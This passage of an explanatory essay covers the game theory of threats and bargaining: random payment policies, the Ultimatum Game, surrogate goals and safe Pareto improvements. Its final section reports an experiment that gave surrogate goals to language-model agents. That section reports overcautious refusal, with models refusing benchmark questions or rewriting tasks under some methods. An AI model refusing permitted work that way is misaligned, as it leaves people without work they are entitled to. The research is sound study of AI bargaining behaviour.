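The policy also does little to protect other trusts when the landowner can't tell the trusts apart. A trust that always refuses costs the landowner 20, which cancels the gains from two trusts that always pay. A trust that pays 66 per cent of the time costs the landowner 0.2 on average, so 50 of them are needed to cancel the gain from one that always pays.

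### Dividing ten dollars

The same approach works in bargaining, where the usual test case is the Ultimatum Game. A proposer suggests how to divide $10 with a responder, who can accept or reject the division. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder that follows causal decision theory will accept $1, since $1 is better than nothing, and a proposer that knows this will offer $1.

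*Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) suggests that a responder who considers $5 a fair share should accept lower offers some of the time, at a rate that leaves the proposer with slightly less than $5 on average. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. If the proposer offers $1 and keeps $9, the probability is slightly below 5/9. If the responder instead rejected every offer below $5, two players who disagreed even slightly about what was fair would get nothing.

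The table compares this rule with how often people accepted each offer in one set of experiments that Yudkowsky cites.

| Offer | Acceptance under the rule | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Acceptance by people | Proposer's average with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.97 | $2.13 | 45% | $3.15 |
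| $2 | 62% | $4.96 | $1.24 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 | 20% | $1.80 |

The proposer does best by offering $5, but loses only a few cents on average by offering less. Yudkowsky intended the loss to be small, because a low offer may come from an honest disagreement about what is fair.

People punish low offers much more severely. Yudkowsky suggests that they may be allowing for "doves", responders who accept almost anything. Suppose most people accept an offer of $3 with a probability of 70 per cent, giving the proposer $4.90 on average, while doves accept it with a probability of 90 per cent, giving $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove and the proposer can't tell which, offering $3 pays better than $5. The other responders would have to reject $3 more often to prevent this.

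In each of these games, the safe rate depends on three results for the player making the demand. Let F be what that player gets from a fair outcome, G what it gets if the other side gives in, and L what it gets if the other side refuses. If the other side gives in with probability q, an unfair demand does worse than a fair outcome when

q × G + (1 − q) × L < F, which rearranges to q < (F − L) / (G − L).

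| Case | F | G | L | Highest safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to fell the wood | 0 | 10 | −20 | 20/30, or 67% |
| Offer of $4 out of $10 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 5/6, or 83% |
| Offer of $1 out of $10 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 5/9, or 56% |
| Refusal to swerve in Chicken | 2 | 5 | −100 | 102/105, or 97% |

In this version of Chicken, if one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 5 and the second gets −1. If they crash, both get −100. If they toss a coin to decide who swerves, each gets 2 on average, which can reasonably be considered fair. If one driver has committed to going straight, the other can swerve 97 per cent of the time. The committed driver then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, slightly less than from the coin toss. The other driver averages about −4, compared with −1 for always swerving and −100 for never swerving.

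The policy works especially well in Chicken because a crash would badly harm the driver who threatens it. Extortionists usually choose threats that would do them much less harm to carry out.

### Accepting worse deals until the two sides meet

Three years earlier, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) had proposed a version without random draws. It considers two programs that play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's code. Each gets 12 if both cooperate throughout, and 8 if both defect throughout. One program might cooperate only on the condition that it can defect in one round while the other cooperates in all four, so that it gets 14 and the other gets 9. The other should refuse, because a program that accepted this would never receive a better proposal.

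The disagreement may be smaller and honest, though. Suppose the first program thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks the first should get 11 and it should get 13 itself. If the first program accepted that split, other programs would have a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. But it can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the second program. The second program then gains nothing by asking for more, because it would have had 12 under the first program's idea of fairness. The second program can safely accept this deal too, because the first gets 10 instead of the 11 that the second considers fair. Both also do better than the 8 they would each get without a deal.

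To find such a deal, each side draws up a list that starts with the outcome it considers fair. Each later outcome is worse for both sides than the one before, and the side making the list usually loses more. One side's list might begin with 100 each, then 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The two sides work down their lists until they find an outcome both will accept. If they find none, they fall back on what they would get without an agreement.

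Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who commented on the proposal, suggested giving each side what the *other* side considers its fair share. In the example, the first program would get 11 instead of 10, and the second 12 instead of 11. But each side's idea of fairness would then affect only the other's payoff, so a program could threaten to lower its opponent's share without losing anything itself. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, it would lose something too. Armstrong had also proved that any bargaining rule that avoids all waste gives someone a reason to lie about what they want.

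*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes the proposal by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. From the outcomes in both sets, the players choose one where neither can do better without the other doing worse. In one example, mutual cooperation would give each player 1, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. For every unit by which a player falls short of 1.1, it requires the other to fall 0.1 further below 0.8. The best outcome both will accept gives each about 0.77, so because of their disagreement each gets about 0.23 less than it would from mutual cooperation.

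### Disagreeing about what is fair

For a threat like the landowner's, the fair outcome is usually that nobody makes a threat. In bargaining, the players need some other way to decide what each deserves, and they can't work it out from their utilities alone. Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal assumes that each side has an idea of fairness, because utilities have no common scale on which to divide them equally.

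Ideas of fairness also vary from place to place. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter in an economics textbook, compares Ultimatum Games played by Kenyan farmers and American students. The farmers always rejected offers of 10 per cent of the money, while the students rejected them slightly less than half the time.

The players' average loss rises quickly as their disagreement grows. If both players in the $10 game think they deserve $5.50, the proposer offers $4.50 and the responder accepts slightly less than 4.50/5.50, or 82 per cent, of the time. If both think they deserve $6, the rate falls to 4/6. If both think they deserve $9, it falls to 1/9, and they lose nearly 90 per cent of the money on average.

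Players could avoid repeated losses by adjusting what they consider fair after a rejection. But if a responder lowers its claim whenever a proposer refuses to meet it, proposers have a reason to refuse. If neither side adjusts, the losses continue for as long as they deal with each other.

### Knowing what the threatener stands to lose

The target can calculate a safe rate only if it knows the threatener's payoffs. Suppose the trust thinks the landowner would lose 20 by felling the wood, but the real loss is 5. If the trust pays 66 per cent of the time, the landowner gains 6.6 − 1.7 = 4.9 per threat on average, so threats are profitable. A landowner therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much it would lose by felling the wood.

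If the trust isn't sure of the cost, it has to use the lowest figure it considers plausible. If the cost might be either 20 or 2, a rate just below 2/3 deters the landowner only when the cost is 20. A rate below 1/6 deters the landowner in both cases, but if a threat comes anyway, the trust loses about 85. If the trust has no idea of the cost, it should always refuse, because no other rate is certain to be low enough.

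The landowner's true payoff also includes anything it gains elsewhere. Yudkowsky describes a seller who accepts an unfairly low price for paperclips but supplies only half as many, so the buyer gains less than it would from a fair deal. This doesn't work if the buyer can get the other half from another seller on the same terms. Similarly, if felling one wood makes other trusts more likely to pay, the landowner loses less than the 20 in the table.

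Outside a laboratory, even a rough estimate can be difficult. *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* (2024) discusses a group of Muslim voters angry about the Biden administration's support for Israel. They expected Donald Trump to support Israel even more, but backed him over Kamala Harris in the hope that Democrats would work harder for their votes next time. The essay quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that a fair change of policy might lose Harris half as many votes elsewhere as it gained her from the group. If she offered less, members could vote for her at a rate that reduced her gain. To set this rate, they would have to know how many other voters each concession would lose her. Yudkowsky said his answer wasn't rigorous, partly because nobody had derived the rule for the Ultimatum Game from first principles.

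### Coming back with a better offer

The safe rates assume that a refusal ends the matter. If the proposer can make another offer, it can exploit the responder. Suppose it first offers $1 and keeps $9, which the responder accepts 55 per cent of the time. If the responder refuses, the proposer offers $5, which the responder always accepts. The results are:

- for the proposer, 0.55 × $9 + 0.45 × $5 = $7.20;
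- for the responder, 0.55 × $1 + 0.45 × $5 = $2.80.

The proposer does even better by raising its offer a dollar at a time. If the responder treats each offer as a new game, the proposer averages about $8.30, because each low offer gives it another chance of acceptance.

The trust has the same problem if the landowner can let a failed threat lapse and make another. If each of two threats has a 66 per cent chance of working, the landowner collects about 88 per cent of the time. Even if the landowner fells the wood after a second refusal, it gains about 6.5 on average. The trust should therefore make one random draw for the whole dispute rather than a new one for each letter.

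A responder can protect itself by rejecting every unfair offer until the proposer has no more offers to make, and only then using the random draw. Bargaining with counteroffers until the proposer stops changing its offer has the same effect. But a responder can't always tell which offer is final, and a proposer sometimes has a good reason to return, such as finding that its alternative was worse than it thought. A responder that never reopened talks would miss deals that both sides wanted, but always reopening them would encourage proposers to start with low offers.

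### Proving that the draw was random

A threatener needs to believe that the target will follow the draw even when it requires refusing a committed threat. The earlier dispute about keeping a resolution therefore applies here, but only to the 34 per cent of cases in which the trust has to refuse. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* presents refusing $4 with 17 per cent probability as rational behaviour that an agent can become known for.

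*Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay by an employee of a financial technology company, describes an attempt to use such a policy at work. Before an annual review, the essay's author told their manager how likely they were to stay in the job after each possible rating:

| Rating | Chance of staying |
|---|---|
| Highest | 100% |
| Average | 90% |
| Below average | 70% |
| Performance improvement plan | 50% |

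The rating was average, and the employee rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The manager didn't see the roll, because the employee didn't want to reveal an intention to leave before finding another job. The employee had offered to publish a hash of the number used to generate the random result, but the manager didn't think this was necessary. A hash is a short code calculated from data, which lets others check later that nobody has changed the data.

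A hash would show that the employee hadn't changed the number after the review, but not that they had chosen it at random. They could have tried several numbers and published the hash of one they liked. A public lottery held after the demand would be harder to manipulate, provided both sides had agreed in advance how to interpret it. (One reader warned that in many workplaces this kind of bargaining would damage trust.)

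Transparency creates a further problem if it lets the threatener predict the draw. Computer programs often produce "random" numbers by applying a fixed calculation to a starting number. A landowner that could read the trust's program and the starting number would know which threats would succeed. It would make only those threats and collect 10 every time. The trust therefore has to reveal its probability of paying but keep the result of each draw unpredictable.

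### Refusing to take part

A target can adopt a random policy without the threatener's agreement, but Yudkowsky's stepwise procedure needs both sides to take part. One side may decline because it expects to win without the procedure.

Critics of the procedure give the example of two AI systems, Friendly and Clippy, whose goals conflict. Clippy is very confident that Friendly will back down without a fight, and wouldn't lose much from a fight anyway. If Clippy joins the procedure, Friendly will know that a disagreement can no longer lead to the worst kind of conflict, and might then ask for more. Clippy expects this, so it refuses to join. The critics doubt that Clippy would have good reason to be so confident, but the procedure doesn't rule it out.

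Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part than if Clippy stays out. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), calls this condition participation independence. If Friendly meets it, taking part doesn't weaken Clippy's bargaining position. But Clippy has to check what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out, and it can't learn that from Friendly's actual demand.

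DiGiovanni and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for programs that renegotiate after a clash. A player never expects to lose by using one if it is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. That condition is easier to believe in their model, because players choose their programs independently and the programs can read each other exactly. Clippy could still expect Friendly to give in, but it would have to be certain that its willingness to renegotiate wouldn't make Friendly bargain harder.

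## Redirecting threats to a harmless target

A surrogate goal doesn't require either side to bargain less hard. It changes only what the landowner destroys after a refusal.

Suppose the conservation trust hands its dealings with landowners to an agent (perhaps a lawyer or a program). The trust is the agent's principal, the party it acts for. The trust instructs the agent to treat "I will burn 20 of my own money" exactly like "I will spend 20 on felling the wood". A landowner can now make either threat and get the same response.

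| What happens | Landowner | Trust, as the agent counts it | Trust, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either threat; the agent pays | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| The agent refuses; the landowner fells the wood | −20 | −100 | −100 |
| The agent refuses; the landowner burns 20 | −20 | −100 | 0 |

If the agent pays nine times in ten, either threat is worth 7 to the landowner on average. The trust loses 19 from a threat to fell the wood (9 in payments and 10 in lost trees), but only the 9 in payments from a threat to burn money. If the trust cared a hundred times as much about the wood and the agent still paid nine times in ten, the loss from a threat to the wood would rise to 1,009, while the loss from a threat to the money would stay at 9. Refusing threats, or paying at random, becomes more dangerous as an agent cares more about what is threatened. With a surrogate goal, caring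 more does not increase the loss, provided the landowner threatens the money and not the trees.

The trust still loses the 9. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* says that the method doesn't stop extortion from draining resources or making extortionists more powerful, and suggests combining it with other defences.

According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 in unpublished work there. Tobias Baumann published the first essay about it in 2017 and coined the term "surrogate goal". Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar.

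Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a surrogate goal, unlike a commitment never to give in, doesn't harm the threatener. The principal also doesn't have to work out how strong its bargaining position is, as it would if it offered the threatener a fixed sum to leave it alone.

### What makes a good surrogate goal

In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob threatens to kill her unless she pays. Alice decides to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. She hopes Bob will threaten to make the sphere instead.

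Such spheres almost never turn up by chance, so the new goal shouldn't interfere with the rest of Alice's life. To be safer still, she could object to a sphere only if somebody made it as part of a threat. But she would then have to recognise threats, which are hard to tell from trades.

The surrogate goal must also be independent of what Alice really cares about. If she chose "prevent murder", a single death threat would target both goals. Even with unrelated goals, Bob might threaten her life and the sphere together to frighten her more, even if she cares more about the sphere than about her life. Baumann therefore prefers a goal with no upper limit on how bad the outcome can be, such as one that makes larger spheres worse. Likewise, if the trust's agent counts burning 40 as twice as bad as burning 20, a landowner who wants a bigger threat can threaten to burn more money instead of also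 threatening the wood.

A surrogate threat should be about as attractive to the threatener as the original one. If it is less attractive, threateners lose by the change and may punish it by targeting the original goal. If it is more attractive, they will make more threats. Alice may have made extortion easier, because death threats are illegal but platinum spheres are legal. A fall in the price of platinum would make it easier still. Burning money avoids some of these problems, because the trust can set the amount equal to the cost of felling.

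If the agent is equally likely to give in to either threat, though, the landowner has no reason to prefer threatening to burn money, and might threaten the wood out of habit. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to threats against the original goal. But some threateners may ignore the surrogate goal out of incompetence, and the agent would then refuse them more often than its principal would have liked.

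Bob also has to believe that Alice cares about the sphere. If he doesn't, he will threaten her life, and she will respond as she would have before, so the new goal neither helps nor harms her. It's easier for Alice to announce the change before making it, because once she cares about spheres, she will want to keep that secret to avoid attracting threats.

*Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that a surrogate goal is hard to make credible if it doesn't affect everyday life. People learn what others value mainly by watching them. Alice avoids danger every day but never spends anything on preventing spheres, so Bob has much better evidence that she cares about her safety than that she cares about spheres. She could spend money on preventing spheres to convince him, but that would be a waste. A transparent agent could avoid this problem, because others could find the goal by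 inspecting the agent instead of waiting for it to act.

But threateners often don't study their targets individually. In a fight, people aim for the face because nearly everyone dislikes being punched there. Someone who claimed to mind a light tap on the chest even more would persuade nobody, unless most people adopted the same convention. Carrying out the original threat can also benefit the threatener in ways that a tap or burning money can't, since a punch can knock the victim out and felling the wood would clear the land.

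Surrogate goals may also fail to redirect threats when several agents care about the same thing. Suppose ten trusts want to protect the same wood, but only one has an agent that cares about burnt money. The landowner may prefer to threaten the wood, because that puts pressure on all ten. If each trust chose a different surrogate goal, the landowner would still need ten threats to put as much pressure on them as one threat to the wood. Baumann thinks agents would need a shared way to match real goals with surrogate ones, so that those who care about the same thing have the same surrogate, but doesn't know how they would agree on it.

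Yudkowsky doubted that an agent would keep a surrogate goal. Once Alice cares about platinum spheres, she has the same reason to protect them that she had to protect her life, so she might add a second surrogate goal or delete the first. Baumann replied that she could also care about keeping her present values, though it isn't clear how to arrange this without blocking changes she might have good reason to make. An updateless agent wouldn't have to change its values. It would take threats against the spheres seriously if that were the best policy for staying alive.

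Baumann also describes a bolder version, in which the agent acts as if something good were terrible. The trust's agent might treat a gift of 20 to a woodland charity as it treats felling, so that a landowner who threatened to make the gift and carried out the threat would be helping to plant trees. Baumann considers this version especially fragile.

### When the trust doesn't know the landowner's costs

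So far, we have assumed that felling and burning would each harm the landowner by exactly 20. In practice, the landowner knows better than the trust how much each would damage the landowner's reputation or how neighbours would react. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this difference in knowledge. The threatener chooses whichever threat would harm it less to carry out, so a trust that wants to be fairly sure of protecting the wood has to make burning less harmful to the landowner than felling, on average.

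A cheaper threat also strengthens the landowner's position. In the model, the two sides settle on the payment that maximises the product of their gains compared with a threat that goes ahead (the Nash bargaining solution). For a fully credible threat, the payment is half the difference between the harm to the target and the threatener's cost:

payment = (h − c) / 2.

With h = 100 and c = 20, the trust would pay 40. If burning cost the landowner only 10 and the agent still counted it as a harm of 100, the trust would pay 45.

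The table applies Baumann's formulas to the wood. It assumes that felling costs the landowner 20 on average, that each cost varies independently with a standard deviation of 5, and that one dispute in ten ends with the landowner carrying out its threat.

| Average cost of burning | Chance that the landowner threatens the money | Average harm avoided | Average rise in payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 5.0 | 1.4 |
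| 15 | 76% | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 92% | 9.2 | 5.1 |

The trust does best near the middle row, where it avoids 7.6 in harm and pays an extra 3. If only one dispute in a hundred ended badly, the harm avoided would be a tenth as large, and the extra payments would exceed it in every row. Even then, the surrogate goal would be worthwhile for a trust that cared a hundred times as much about the wood. An agent that cares more about the real target can give away more to keep threats off it and still benefit.

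A landowner may also be unsure how the trust's agent will react to an unfamiliar threat. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, shows that a cautious threatener may prefer the original target even if the surrogate looks more vulnerable on average. In one of the essay's examples, a threatener facing a target of vulnerability x gets a utility of 1 − 1/x, which falls steeply for very tough targets and levels off for very soft ones. Suppose the wood's vulnerability is known to be 2, while the money's is equally likely to be 1 or 4. The money's average vulnerability is higher, at 2.5, but threatening it gives an expected utility of 0.375, against 0.5 for the wood. To change the landowner's mind, the trust would have to reduce this uncertainty or make the surrogate goal much easier to exploit.

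### Improving a game without predicting it

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) turned the idea into a general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They imagine players who send representatives to play a game for them, normally with instructions to play as well as they can. Before the game, the players can agree to limit which actions the representatives consider and to have them value outcomes differently from the players. The agreement is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every player at least as well off as they would have been without it, however the representatives would have played the original game.

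Oesterheld and Conitzer begin with two countries that both want a desert with oil and fear a war if both insist on having it. DiGiovanni and colleagues give a similar example, in which two parties would by default fight over a territory. The parties instead instruct their delegates to hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as the war would, which avoids deaths without reducing either side's prospects.

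To judge an ordinary agreement, players must compare it with what would happen without it, and they may disagree about that. In Chicken, if each driver expects the other to swerve, both will refuse to toss a coin to decide who swerves, even though the toss looks like an obvious improvement. A safe Pareto improvement should appeal to both drivers because it leaves them at least as well off whichever one is right.

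The theory relies on two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, explain why something like the second assumption is necessary. A game may have several equilibria, so without an assumption that links the outcomes of different games, it is unclear how to say which of any two games is better. In the case of the wood, the second assumption means that the agent pays as often when the landowner threatens the money as when the threat is to the trees.

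### Programs that settle after a clash

The players may still disagree about which improvement to adopt. In Chicken, they could replace the crash with a fair coin toss or one that favours the first driver, and either would be better than crashing. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem.

The renegotiating programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of the problem. Each program contains a default program, which specifies how its owner would have played without renegotiation. When two renegotiating programs meet, they compute the outcome their defaults would produce. If that outcome is wasteful, each program outputs an improvement it would accept, and they adopt the improvement if both outputs match. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

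Getting both programs to name the same outcome is hard, so in a more flexible version each program lists *every* improvement it would accept. In the earlier example, two people's assistants each insist on a different meeting time. The first person would get 3 from slot 1, the second would get 3 from slot 2, and each would get 1 from slot 3. The first assistant can list slot 1 and every outcome that is no better for either person than slot 1, and the second can do the same with slot 2. Slot 3 is on both lists, so the two people meet then. If the second assistant had also listed slot 1, the first person could still have got 3.

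Adding slot 3 to a fixed list could hurt the first person, because the programs might settle on it when they would otherwise have found something better for that person. Each program therefore makes its list depend on the other's. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a player always expects to do at least as well by using a program that guarantees it the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. In the meeting example, this guarantees each person 1 instead of 0. The players have to be certain that others won't respond to a longer list by bargaining harder, and they don't always have a reason to go beyond the guaranteed amount.

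The efficient outcomes in the threat game are no threat, (0, 0), and payment, (10, −10), so the same guarantee would give the landowner at least 0 and the trust at least −10. If neither program gave in, the trust would lose at most 10 instead of 100. But the landowner would lose nothing instead of 20, so a landowner who expected every trust to renegotiate would have little reason to fear a refusal. The proof takes each player's beliefs about the other as given, so it doesn't cover a rise in threats as renegotiation becomes common. A surrogate goal avoids this particular problem because the landowner still loses 20 when the agent refuses.

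### Playing with tokens

Players can also change the stakes without giving anyone new goals. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can verify afterwards. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) builds on a device from that work called a token game. Each player privately writes down a move, and they all reveal their moves together. The moves have no effect by themselves, but the players have committed to real actions that depend on them.

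Their first example is a version of Chicken in which the second player has an extra action, conceding. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

| Chicken with Concede | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | (−9, −9) | (5, 1) | (8, 0) |
| Player 1 swerves | (1, 5) | (3, 3) | (8, 0) |

The second player would never concede, because swerving is better whatever the first player does. But conceding produces the largest total, 8, and the players can use it if the first player makes a payment afterwards. They agree to play this token game instead:

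| Token game | Player 2 writes "dare" | Player 2 writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 writes "dare" | (−2, −2) | (5, 3) |
| Player 1 writes "swerve" | (3, 5) | (4, 4) |

If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes in the real game, which gives (8, 0), and the first then transfers 3 to the second, which makes it (5, 3). If both write "swerve", the second concedes and receives 4. If both write "dare", they use a random draw that makes them crash for real with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, so each gets −2 on average.

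The token game must give the players the same reasons to dare or swerve as the original did, so they can't simply remove the crash. Each token payoff is half the original payoff plus 2.5, which halves every difference between a player's payoffs. In both games, daring is the better choice for a player who thinks the other has less than a 1/6 chance of daring. The players should therefore write "dare" exactly when they would have dared in the original game, and each result is at least as good for both as the one it replaces.

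Burning money can work similarly in a threat. Without a surrogate goal, a landowner would never threaten to burn its own money, just as the second player would never concede. Both actions become useful once the players give them a new meaning.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe a way to involve an outsider. In ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, every outcome except a crash gives the players a total of 6, and a crash gives them −18. The players commit to avoiding a real crash whatever they write, but to paying an outside bettor 24 if both write "dare". Payments between the players make the token game as good or bad for each of them as the original. The players then sell the bettor the right to the 24. A bettor who thinks each player will dare one time in six values it at 24/36, or 2/3, and the players share the price. So that the sale doesn't affect how they play, the bettor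 must have no other contact with them, and the price stays hidden until they have finished.

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. They drew every payoff uniformly from 0 to 1 and checked which methods could produce a safe Pareto improvement.

| Method | Games with an improvement | Games where only one player can gain | Games where the players prefer different improvements |
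|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Giving representatives different utilities | 6.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Tokens | 9.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Tokens, with burning of utility | 10.6% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Tokens, with payments between players | 46.3% | 33.0% | 8.4% |

Payments make tokens useful in five times as many games, but in most of those games only one player can gain. The other player has no reason to object, but also no reason to make any effort. Surrogate goals fall under the method in the second row, which rarely produces an improvement, but when it does, the players almost never have anything to argue about. Random payoffs don't resemble real disputes, so these figures can be used to compare the methods but not to predict how often they would help in practice.

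### Whether anyone would go on bargaining as before

All these methods assume that people will behave in the safer game as they would have in the dangerous one, and critics have concentrated on this assumption. When the landowner threatens to burn money, the trust itself would lose 10 if its agent paid and nothing if the agent refused, so it would like the agent to refuse every time. If the trust secretly made the agent more likely to refuse and the landowner found out, the landowner would go back to threatening the wood.

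One critic illustrates this with bandits who ambush caravans. The merchants have their guards treat toy guns exactly like real ones, including falling down and playing dead when hit. The payoffs to a caravan are:

| | Bandits with real guns | Bandits with toy guns |
|---|---|---|
| The caravan resists | −2 | 9 |
| The caravan gives in | 3 | 4 |

A merchant does better by giving in when most bandits carry real guns, but by sending out guards who always resist once more than half carry toy guns. Merchants can make this switch without planning it, because if some caravans happen to be tougher than others, they will earn more and other merchants will copy them. Bandits who foresee this will keep their real guns, and if they and the merchants each expect the other side to adjust, people will get shot.

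Oesterheld replied that he and others working on the idea already knew about this requirement, and that it is often easier to meet than the critic suggests. An agent that changes its own values immediately will make all later decisions with the new ones, so it won't be tempted to exploit the change. Principals can also bind themselves. For example, two people who send lawyers to a negotiation could sign contracts that pay the lawyers according to how well they do in the *altered* game. If a client then told their lawyer never to give in, the lawyer would lose money by obeying.

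Oesterheld accepted that clients might prefer a more aggressive lawyer, but doubted that they could easily tell which lawyers were aggressive, and pointed out that they might just hire their usual lawyer. The critic suspected that people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise.

Another participant in the discussion thought the critic had the wrong commitment in mind. Beyond promising to treat toy guns like real ones, the merchants should promise to resist as often as they would have in a world where bandits only had real guns, and bandits should switch to toy guns only in return for that promise. A caravan known for keeping this promise would meet toy guns while its rivals met real ones. The critic agreed that this would work but could not see how people would make such a promise, since a world without toy guns might have developed quite differently. To the critic, it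 seemed more feasible for an extremely powerful AI system.

A poorly designed agent might also waste effort on its surrogate goal, for example by campaigning for a ban on toy guns. The players can avoid this by leaving the representatives' goals unchanged and agreeing to replace certain outcomes after the representatives have chosen. But a player in a long series of disputes might turn down a good agreement to look tough, hoping to get a better one next time.

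If the method works, it is puzzling that people don't seem to use it. The critic guessed that they do use it without noticing, as when two people shout at each other instead of hitting each other. Baumann wonders whether people's strong feelings about the burning of flags or holy books work like a surrogate goal, with the flag standing in for the country. Companies could use similar agreements to avoid costly competition, but such agreements would often be illegal because competition benefits customers.

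Oesterheld had less sympathy for the complaint that players still have to bargain over which improvement to adopt. He compared it to complaining that the smallpox vaccine doesn't cure cancer. He added that the choice matters less than it might seem in threat games, because any improvement that the players can't safely improve further already removes most of the harm from the worst outcome.

### Trying it on language models

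In their 2026 experiment, Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give surrogate goals to AI agents built on language models. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells David, a restaurant owner, to buy a listing in its online directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money spreading rumours about his business, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount. Each scenario also had a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

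Before the researchers could test surrogate goals, they had to change how the models handled ordinary threats. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the task trivial, since an agent that refuses everything already treats all threats alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake nine very salty loaves, as readily as to real ones. The researchers suspect this is because people who make such threats in the models' training text usually have some reason to think the listener will care. They added instructions that made the models' responses more varied and told the models to refuse pointless threats, so the results apply to models that had already been given this guidance.

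They compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The instructions explain surrogate goals, tell the model to adopt one, and give examples of different kinds of threat.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- **Three steps.** The model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version.
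- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure, with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Each of the three steps takes place in a separate conversation, so the model that decides whether to pay never sees the original threat. If it did, it might realise that refusing wouldn't harm the user, and refuse more often. The three-step method therefore guards against the temptation the critic described in merchants, but it can't stop a company from choosing a tougher model.

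The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. They compared the original model's rate for the ordinary threat with the altered model's rate for the surrogate threat, squared the difference, and averaged the result over the scenarios. If the original model gave in to a threat of rumours 40 per cent of the time and the altered model gave in to a threat of burnt money 50 per cent of the time, that scenario would add 0.1², or 0.01. They also corrected for the error from small samples.

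Fine-tuning came closest to the goal, with the three-step method a close second and prompting far behind. The order was the same for every model, but GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, so the three-step method produced usable answers for it in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Models fine-tuned on their own earlier answers did better than models fine-tuned on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

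A surrogate goal should also leave the rest of a model's behaviour unchanged. Fine-tuning and the three-step method barely changed the responses to ordinary threats, but prompting changed them noticeably. To test whether the models had started protecting money for its own sake, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which nobody had made a threat but an agent could stop money from burning.

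| Method | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with written reasoning before the answer | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

The researchers consider a change of more than 10 points unacceptable in most circumstances. On tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect. Prompting greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because the model refused more questions. It did not lower GPT-4's scores, but it made GPT-4 much more likely to refuse when asked whether it agreed with various statements. Overall, the researchers favour the three-step method, which leaves a message unchanged if the first step finds no surrogate threat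 in it.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024. Much more capable models have since replaced them, so the exact error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The difficulty of deciding what counts as an equivalent response is less likely to go away with better models. In the experiment, an agent could only give in or refuse. A real business might answer a smear campaign with its own advertisements, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be. A smear campaign might also draw in a third company that would ignore the burning of money.

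The study did not test whether a threatener could verify the surrogate goal. The scenarios fixed the threat in advance, so no threatener had to choose between burning money and doing harm. A real threatener would want to know that the agent's owner was running the three steps, and that the model making the final decision was no more resistant to threats than the one the owner would have used without those steps.
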